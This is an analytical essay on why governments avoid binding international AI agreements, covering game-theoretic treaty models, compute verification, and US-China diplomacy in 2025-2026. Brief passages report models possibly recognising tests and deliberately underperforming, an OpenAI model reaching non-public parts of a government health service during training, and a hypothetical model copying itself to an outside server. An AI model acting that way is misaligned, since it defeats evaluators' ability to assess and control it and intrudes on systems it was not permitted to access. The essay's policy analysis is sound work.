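The Labour government that followed dropped the test. It agreed with MPs that the most powerful models needed binding rules, promised a consultation "shortly" and said it would put the testing institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said Labour would work to make the companies' commitments mandatory, according to the campaign group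 ControlAI. For a time, the government intended to write those pledges into law. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, recommended a narrow bill that would build on them, but it opposed turning the testing institute into a regulator because companies might stop trusting it.

No such law has followed. Asked about compulsion in July 2026, Narayan told MPs that legislation might eventually be part of the government's approach. He again cited the success of voluntary arrangements, mentioning that the institute already had early access to models.

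By December the government was giving a different reason. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing in a BBC interview, arguing that a British law could cut the country off from models developed abroad, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He said an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). That worry would exist even if no company had signed a pledge. It is also hard to reconcile with the AI laws that California and the EU have passed.

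## Why do governments avoid binding deals on AI?

Reynolds was pointing to a real difficulty when he said that no single country could pass an AI law. A government that restrains its own developers suffers the drawbacks immediately and gains little if foreign developers carry on. A treaty is supposed to solve this by making each country's restraint conditional on the others'. Whether a treaty can do so depends largely on how much a government would gain by cheating and how soon the others would notice.

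### The arithmetic of restraint

Suppose two countries decide every year whether to hold back their most capable AI models or to race. Each country's payoff for the year depends on what both of them do:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country holds back** | R = 3 (mutual restraint) | S = 0 (restraint alone) |
| **This country races** | T = 5 (racing alone) | P = 1 (mutual racing) |

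Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does best if it races while the other holds back, next best if both hold back, worse if both race, and worst if it alone holds back. If these outcomes are worth 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, racing is better whatever the other country does. A country that races gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would have had 3 each if both had held back.

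If the countries face the same choice every year, they also have a future to protect. Suppose each promises to hold back for as long as the other does, and to race for good once it discovers cheating. Let δ be the weight that a country gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, so that at δ = 0.7 a payoff of 10 next year is worth 7 now. If cheating takes k years to come to light, the cheater gets T for k years and P in every year after that. A country that complies gets R every year. Complying is at least as good when

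R/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The table gives the smallest δ at which restraint holds, with R = 3 and P = 1:

| | Found after 1 year | Found after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| T = 9 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Take a country with δ = 0.7 and T = 5. Complying forever is worth 10 to it. Cheating is worth about 7.3 if the other side finds out after one year, but about 12.1 if it takes three. Slower detection would therefore lead the same government to break a treaty it would otherwise keep.

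A signature alone changes none of these numbers, but a treaty can change them by adding inspectors, who shorten k, or a penalty for cheating. In the three-year case, a penalty worth slightly more than 6, imposed when the cheating is discovered, would make compliance the better choice. Damage to a government's reputation might count as part of that penalty. A signature can also help two governments that already want restraint to settle on it, because mutual racing remains stable in this model however patient they are.

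The model simplifies by treating each country as a single decision-maker, assuming that nobody raises a false alarm, and keeping the payoffs fixed. If a lead in AI proved decisive, there might be no later rounds in which to punish the cheater. The formula also omits S, the victim's payoff, because it is used only to determine whether a country would cheat. But a government that fears permanent inferiority may refuse even a small chance of receiving S.

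### Why a pause gets harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) drops the assumption that conditions stay fixed and models a mutual pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Neither trains better models during the pause, but both keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After one year of compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The gap between their models has not changed, but the leader has less time to notice the cheating and respond.

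Inspections must therefore become more intensive, and more expensive, as the pause goes on. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. An agreement is harder to sustain between close rivals, since a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

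The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, with no evidence for the most important of them. The mechanism is more persuasive than the numbers, and it is a problem for the five-year pause between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Gan's example also shows that deterring cheating is different from preventing it. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. But if the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time, a risk that a defence ministry might not accept.

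### Do governments want restraint at all?

Researchers also disagree about whether the prisoner's dilemma is the right model. If an AI race could end in disaster for everyone, racing alone may be worth less than mutual restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes this view and treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. Suppose T, the payoff for racing alone, falls from 5 to 2 in the example above. A country should then hold back if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth 9 instead of 3, a 12.5% chance would be enough. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore argues that verification, or checking that others comply, could be far from perfect and still make a deal possible.

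*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for both models. In it, two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant work. If governments think losing control would do little harm compared with the benefit of winning, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If they think the harm would be very great, both pause without needing a treaty. Between these extremes, either each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, or the leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because neither side can count on winning.

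Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they cite polls and expert statements as signs that perceived risk is rising. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence in October 2025. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern for two competing companies. The companies race when risk is low, don't race when it is high, and can do either in between. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide its progress until release, much as a larger k makes it harder in the simple model.

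A government may also think that it is better for everyone to race than for everyone to hold back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. Over the whole game, two careful players get 59 each, while two careless ones get 68 each multiplied by the probability that they avoid disaster. The careless pair therefore does better unless the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. The numbers are invented, but a government that reasoned this way and put the risk at 5% would reject a treaty even if inspections were perfect.

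A government may refuse to sign a binding deal because it distrusts its rivals or because it simply wants to race. It is hard to tell from the outside which reason applies, since in either case the government can blame the other side. Better verification would help only with governments that refuse out of distrust.

### Many countries, but few with the chips

When more than two countries are involved, each can also stay out of a treaty while the others restrain themselves. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In both of its models, when many countries shared a resource, a treaty achieved little more than the countries would have achieved without one.

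As a simplified example, suppose a country that exercises restraint loses 5 points of benefit but gives every country, including itself, 2 points of added safety. If ten countries all exercise restraint, each gains 15 overall. One country acting alone loses 3, and two acting together lose 1 each. Three gain 1 each, so a treaty among three is worth having. But a fourth country would gain 6 by staying out and only 3 by joining, so it stays out. None of the three will leave, because the other two would then abandon restraint and the leaver's gain would fall from 1 to 0. The treaty therefore stops at three members and produces a total gain of 45 across the ten countries, out of a possible 150. With 100 countries, it would still stop at three and would produce only 3% of the gain from full cooperation.

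One of Barrett's models also gives a reason to doubt the threat to race permanently. The model allows only punishments that the parties would not want to renegotiate later. Once a country has been caught cheating, both sides would do better by returning to restraint, so a potential cheat may not believe the punishment will last.

Participation looks like an easier problem for frontier AI than for climate change. According to the United Nations panel, the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, most of it in the United States. The supply chain is even more concentrated. The panel lists three steps at which a single company has at least 80% of the world market: Nvidia in designing AI chips, TSMC in making the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML in the machines that print them. An agreement could therefore cover most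 of the world's known AI computing power without solving Barrett's problem for 193 countries.

But concentration also gives the United States and China something close to a veto. In the ten-country example, any three countries are enough. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States would leave out most of the relevant computing power, and one without China would leave out the United States' main competitor.

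Members of an AI agreement might press outsiders to join by refusing to sell them chips. Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that an agreement has to enforce participation as well as compliance, but warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility. A threat to withhold chips would be more credible than most because there are few alternative suppliers, but the chipmakers and their governments would have to give up the sales.

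### What inspectors could check

Researchers published several detailed verification plans in 2025 and 2026. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that checking compliance with many possible agreements is probably feasible, even at short notice, given substantial political will and some participation by the countries under inspection. What inspectors could do varies a good deal with what a treaty limits:

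| Object of the treaty | What inspectors could check now | What they could not yet check reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | New output from a handful of factories; the owners of most existing chips | The location of every existing chip |
| Data centres | Most large sites, from satellite images and public records | Small sites, and large ones that a state deliberately hides |
| Training runs | Billing records, power use and types of work at cooperative cloud companies | The true amount of computing used by an operator determined to cheat |
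| Safety tests | Whether a developer ran an agreed test and what it reported | Whether the model behaved as it would in normal use |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals. They think inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site, because few factories make them, and could control the chips there, if necessary by cutting the power. Finding chips that a country has hidden is much harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further work would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

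Large data centres are much easier to detect than small ones. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd on such a small building. One with a tenth of that computing power can use the same kind of rooftop chillers as a hospital, and one with 100 chips fits inside a shipping container. A program that identifies data centres in satellite images found all the sites above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below, though there were only four of these and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state actively hides its sites.

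How much these limits matter depends on where a treaty sets its ceiling on training. Four of the eight proposals set one, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ computing operations. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would pass the lowest ceiling in about a month but would need almost 80 years to reach the highest. A high ceiling is therefore far easier to police, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to get dangerous capabilities from less computing.

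*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty written by researchers, proposes the lowest ceiling. Operators would declare how they use their chips, and inspectors could limit the speed of connections between chips so that a data centre could run existing models but not train large new ones. The draft would also require monitoring of clusters of as few as 16 H100s. These are too small for satellites to find, so the treaty would have to rely on declarations, chip tracking and informants.

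Checking AI training directly requires technology that is mostly unfinished. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty most needs are the least mature. Software can already recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, but only at cloud providers that cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Meters built into chips could count operations directly. By one estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these meters and another four years to get them into wide enough use.

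*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what goes into and out of a computing cluster when the two sides do not trust the same hardware. This would give inspectors raw evidence, but they would still have to decide whether the work was allowed. Progress in AI also comes from better algorithms, which do not show up in satellite images. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on the research itself.

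A treaty that required models to pass safety tests would face a different problem. The UN panel warns that models may recognise when someone is testing them and could deliberately perform worse on tests of dangerous abilities. An inspector who watched the whole test could therefore still reach the wrong conclusion about what a model can do.

Even good inspections carry a security risk that engineering may not remove. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector with access to a data centre may learn how to attack it or steal the models inside. Gan's model includes the financial cost of monitoring but not this risk, so it may overstate how long a pause would last.

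### Getting a treaty approved at home

A government that wants a treaty may be unable to ratify it. Under the US Constitution, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, three years after President Clinton signed it.

A president can bind the United States under international law without the Senate's consent to a treaty by making an executive agreement. But a president generally cannot create new duties for AI companies that way. Congress would have to pass a law unless an existing one gave the government enough power. A later president might also withdraw from the agreement.

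Ratification is easier in other countries. In Britain, the government normally has to put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by objecting. In China, the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies important treaties and is unlikely to resist one that the leadership has accepted. Ratification is therefore mainly an American problem, but it affects everyone who negotiates with the United States, because they may make concessions to get an American signature and the United States may never ratify the treaty.

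Political turnover also makes restraint harder in the repeated game. Suppose a government values next year's benefits at 0.9 times this year's, but sees a 20% chance each year that an election somewhere will end the agreement. It then values next year's benefits from cooperation at only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times this year's. That is below the 0.79 needed when cheating takes three years to detect, so restraint fails even though the government is patient.

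### Uncertainty about what to regulate

Negotiators also have to decide what a treaty should limit, and the obvious measures quickly become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. According to Ansari, the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, or about sixteenfold in two years. A fixed threshold that once covered only the leading models therefore soon covers many ordinary ones. Better methods may also let a developer build something dangerous without exceeding it.

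Supporters of a treaty reply that its numbers need not be permanent. A framework treaty can put the lasting duties in its main text and the technical limits in an annex that the parties update. The European Commission can already change the threshold in the AI Act. Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, which could leave different countries under different limits. But drafters can choose a faster procedure, such as one in which a new limit binds every party that does not object within six months.

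A flexible treaty with annexes that can be updated deals well with the worry about outdated numbers. It helps less if governments are unsure whether to limit computing power, particular abilities or particular uses, because a new annex cannot easily repair a treaty that regulates the wrong thing. Governments would also have to sign before they knew what the treaty would require. Letting them opt out of new limits would reassure them, but the country that most needs restraining could opt out too.

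### The case that binding rules would do harm

Some opponents think a treaty would be undesirable even if governments could agree on one and enforce it. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The last objection would not apply if China also kept the treaty, but the other two would. A pause on frontier models would also delay any medical and scientific advances they might bring, which would hurt the people who would have benefited. Other critics, cited by Fudenberg and Koh, warn that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

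Gan's results offer some evidence that poorly designed rules can backfire. In one scenario, a risk ceiling on the leading country's developers cuts the chance that their own systems cause a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But if the follower keeps racing, the ceiling raises the worldwide chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader at the most dangerous stage and gives the follower time to catch up. A different rule, which reserves a quarter of the leader's computing power for safety research and allows 5% for improving capabilities, lowers the worldwide chance to 41%. The percentages are illustrative, but they suggest that a rule's design matters as much as whether it is binding.

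The case for waiting is stronger for some rules than for others. Governments have good reason not to commit to a detailed list of permitted training methods while those methods change every few months. A duty to report serious incidents or declare large data centres would be much less likely to become obsolete, and would not require anyone to stop development. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can already constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

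Waiting may also make a later treaty harder to verify. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay this concentrated for long, while the hardware checks that depend on that concentration need years of development. A government that postpones a treaty until the dangers are clearer may face more factories to inspect and more countries able to break the rules.

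## How has rivalry between the United States and China shaped the forums?

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, so an agreement to limit frontier AI would need both of them. Each has built its own coalition instead, and in 2026 their presidents began to discuss AI directly. Their rivalry makes such limits much harder to negotiate, but it is a weaker explanation for why allied governments have not made binding commitments to each other.

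### The United States changes the subject

The Biden administration endorsed the Bletchley declaration alongside China only two weeks after tightening its controls on selling AI chips to China. For a time the two governments also supported each other's non-binding resolutions at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI that China co-sponsored. That July, with American support, it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

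American policy changed after President Trump took office in January 2025. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President Vance asked for more attention to AI's opportunities and warned other governments against buying subsidised technology from authoritarian states, which he said would use it to get into the buyers' information systems. He did not name China, but his examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and Chinese companies are leading suppliers of both.

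The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made it a goal to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It also listed bodies including the OECD and the G7, and said too many of them promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, so the administration was objecting to the rules themselves as well as to Chinese influence.

That September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". But the United States did not rule out every agreement. A day earlier, Trump had promised the General Assembly an international effort to use AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons.

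The administration has since built a coalition called Pax Silica to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and critical minerals. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten new partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which favours a pro-growth approach. The American government collected signatures for this statement less than three years after endorsing a text about catastrophic risk.

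Pax Silica has modest funding so far. The State Department expects to give three projects between $1 million and $50 million each. The plan starts with a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. Several specialists at the Brookings discussion in July questioned what the initiative offers without a public roadmap.

The signatories and Taiwan, which endorsed the principles in a separate statement, together have authority over Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the three companies at the main chokepoints in the chip supply chain. This group could deny chips to countries that broke an AI agreement, but for now its members are trying to secure their own supplies.

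### China builds an organisation

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the day after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. The initiative calls for human control over AI and for testing systems according to their level of risk. It also objects, in a fairly clear reference to American export controls, to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and to the use of technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt supply chains.

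China's public position has changed less than the American one since then. In October 2026 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China risks little by calling for global rules while the United States rejects them. China has not proposed a binding limit on its own developers, and it abstained when the UN's disarmament committee first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023.

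Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in the same city, with the UN secretary-general present. Besides China, the founders were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve other Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). At least five more countries signed on 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

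The fullest account of the agreement's terms comes from Chinese state media. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The organisation is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and equitable.

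The terms that China Daily describes create an organisation, but none of them limits AI models, requires testing or provides for inspections. Although the founding agreement of an international organisation is normally a binding treaty once it enters into force, the duties it creates mostly concern the organisation itself, such as paying contributions and respecting its legal immunities.

The organisation could still matter later, because a permanent staff can draft standards, or even a treaty, and keep working on them between meetings. In the short term, China is offering practical help. Xi promised to fund 5,000 AI research projects, along with training programmes and cooperation centres, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

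Speakers at the Brookings discussion saw the organisation as more about appearances than clear commitments, and said it had no Western members and few African ones. The complaint about Africa seems overstated, since ten of the 29 founders are African. The absence of rich democracies matters more, because China is the only founder with several leading AI developers.

| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
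|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Participants | 24 signatories by the end of June 2026 | 29 founders, and at least five more by the end of July |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Intergovernmental organisation with a founding treaty |
| Main subject | Supply chains for chips, AI and minerals | Cooperation, access and governance |
| Known limits on frontier models | None | None |

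Some technical work is splitting too. The network of AI safety institutes does not include China, and in July a Chinese government research academy launched its own international initiative to pool methods for evaluating models. Two groups that test models differently may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, even without political motives.

### Three presidential meetings

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed to set up a council on trade. In September, China's commerce ministry said that officials had held their first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had already discussed AI risks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks did not become regular.

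On 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). In his opening remarks, Xi called for keeping AI "always under human control".

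The United States and China nevertheless agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. Each government published its own summary, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the American summary, the countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November". In the Chinese one, they agreed to establish an AI Dialogue and would hold the next exchange "in November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese summary does not use the term.

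These differences are small, but treaty negotiators would have had to resolve them. The two summaries match on substance. The governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a way to communicate about incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

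The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulations to control AI and would not allow them.

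Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says the understanding is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later says it is that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a commander ordered an attack and a drone then chose its own targets, the drone would satisfy the second description, because a human launched the operation, but violate the first.

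The narrower version would add to the understanding Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new one also covers conventional operations, but neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). American policy is also changing. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

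The conference on autonomous weapons was meeting in Geneva that same week, but the two presidents' understanding did not lead either country to propose putting human control into a treaty.

### What the incident channel lacks

Much of the arrangement remains undefined, and most of what is public comes from American officials.

| Part of the arrangement | What officials have announced | What is still undefined |
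|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Either side can promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models | Which incidents count, who staffs the channel, and what happens after an alert |
| AI dialogue | An exchange of views on risks and benefits | Whether China accepts the American agenda, and when the next session will be |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Both leaders are in favour, according to Trump | What the guardrails are |
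| Military AI | Humans must be involved, according to Bessent | Which decisions this covers, and what counts as involvement |

An incident in June 2026 shows why the threshold for an alert matters. During internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, U.S. officials would have had to decide whether to call Beijing, how quickly, and how much to disclose about an American company's model. Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has published anything that would have helped them decide.

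In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports his warning and his comparison with Cold War crisis contacts. The comparison is useful because the earlier agreements were specific. The 1963 memorandum that created the Washington-Moscow hotline set out the cable route and the equipment, and made each government responsible for getting messages to its leader promptly. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war.

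The United States and the Soviet Union took eight years to get from a teleprinter hotline to a legal duty to use it. The AI channel is only a few months old, so its gaps do not prove that it will fail. But a serious AI incident is harder to define than a nuclear detonation. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether a model copying itself to an outside server counts as an incident if it does no damage there.

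On 10 November Bessent had said that the two sides would use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary listed neither subject. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the November session. If officials held it separately from the Shenzhen summit, neither government appears to have publicised it.

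Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their most pressing business is trade, including tariff cuts and the trade truce. They could also use the meeting to define what counts as an incident or to name the officials who will run the channel, neither of which requires a treaty.

### Chips, copying and trust

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has revised the rules repeatedly. The latest restrictions came on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and cover computing power that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials had kept chip controls out of the September talks on the incident channel.

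Keeping chip export controls separate from talks on AI safety probably made it easier to agree on a channel for those talks. It also gave up a possible trade in which the United States would relax some controls in return for limits on Chinese training that inspectors could verify. Without such an offer, Chinese officials have reason to suspect that American safety proposals, like the controls, are meant to keep China behind. American officials can reply that chips sold without verification could be used to train the models they fear, and that relaxing the controls would be hard to reverse.

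The controls may also speed up the spread of chipmaking, which would make a later agreement harder to verify. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply chain, but he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

American companies and officials also accuse Chinese developers of improperly distilling American models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in February 2026. Companies commonly distill their own models, but American developers prohibit competitors from distilling them. A company that thinks a rival is copying its models will be reluctant to describe those models' abilities in detail, even in a report about an accident.

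Copying could also leave a leader less time to respond to cheating, because a follower can close part of the gap by training on the leader's outputs. American politicians who believe Chinese companies steal models will find it hard to defend a deal that depends on Chinese promises.

Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. That seems realistic because two governments could, for example, agree on how to describe an incident without telling each other how a model works.

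The United States and China have agreed on general statements despite their distrust over chips. China endorsed the Bletchley declaration two weeks after one round of US chip export controls and agreed to "minimum guardrails" three days after another. Distrust is more likely to hinder negotiations that require details, such as the location of data centres or the results of dangerous-capability tests.

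### Middle powers keep their options open

Most other governments want to use AI from at least one of the two powers without depending on either. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists it among the founders of the Chinese-led organisation. Brazil also signed that agreement in Shanghai, a month after attending the G7 summit as a partner country. Neither Pax Silica nor the Chinese-led organisation requires its members to reject the other.

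The EU has gone furthest in making its own rules, yet it joined Pax Silica a month after ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention. European governments evidently think they can regulate American companies and still cooperate with Washington on chips. The Netherlands has a particular interest because American export policy affects where ASML, a Dutch company, can sell its machines.

Britain has stayed closer to the United States. It was one of the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration, and its government rejects compulsory testing partly because it fears losing access to foreign models. India joined Pax Silica during its AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but kept the summit declaration broad enough for China to endorse.

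Access to AI models has become more urgent for many of these governments. According to Tanner and colleagues, many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance of continued access to American frontier models after an export-control order in June briefly cut off two of Anthropic's. Several companies use a mixture of American and Chinese models, or have turned to Chinese ones where American ones are less affordable or accessible. A government in this position has reason to avoid offending either the United States or China.

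Middle powers could still make binding commitments to each other without the United States or China. Britain, France, Canada and Japan, for instance, could require any company that sells a frontier model in their markets to report serious incidents to all four governments. American developers would then have to report incidents to sell there, much as they do under the EU's AI Act. All four countries called for better incident reporting when they signed November's Paris Call, but they left it voluntary.

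### Is rivalry the main obstacle?

Rivalry is probably the largest obstacle to a treaty that limits how capable AI models may become. Both governments regard AI as a source of military and economic strength. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". How much restraint China would accept is also uncertain. Specialists at the Brookings discussion disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of AI with general human-level abilities.

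Rivalry does not seem to explain the lack of binding rules more generally, however, because most allies have not bound themselves to each other either. The G7 countries have no treaty on frontier AI, and none of them has ratified the Council of Europe's convention in its own name. The EU is the main exception, and its 27 members could adopt a binding AI law because they already shared institutions with the power to make one.

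Rivalry may prevent binding commitments even in forums that exclude China, because allies may avoid binding each other if any restraint would help China. This explanation is plausible for a pause or a limit on computing power, but it does not work well for less demanding duties. A rule that G7 governments must tell each other about a serious AI incident within three days would hardly slow an American developer. At Évian in June, according to Tanner and colleagues, the G7 discussed sharing information about incidents, but it did not create a legal duty to do so.

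The timing of the American change also suggests that domestic politics played a part. The United States was already competing with China and restricting chip exports when it supported Bletchley and signed the Council of Europe's convention. It reversed its position on AI forums after the Trump administration took office. That administration often cites China, but it also objects to regulation itself, including rules from bodies that China does not belong to.

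Rivals can make binding agreements when both expect to benefit. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and they had far less trade and fewer diplomatic contacts than the United States and China have today. Hostility alone therefore does not explain the lack of binding commitments on AI. The 1963 treaty does not make an AI treaty likely, however, because nuclear tests in the atmosphere were much easier to detect than secret training runs. The two governments would also need a limit worth agreeing on and a way to check it, and they have not yet agreed on what counts as an incident.

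## What difference do companies and civil society make?

Only states can make a treaty, but AI companies know more about frontier models than most states do. Companies have mostly used their access to the forums to ask for common standards, and in 2026 several of their leaders also asked for laws. Campaigners and academics can now attend more of the meetings, but there is little sign that they have changed what governments agree to.

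### Why hosts invite AI companies

A government that wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into a hospital network usually has to ask the developer for access, because the developer has the model, the test data and most of the people who understand both. Richardson (2026) reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* that the American delegate in Geneva said companies often understand AI development better than governments and should help to shape standards.

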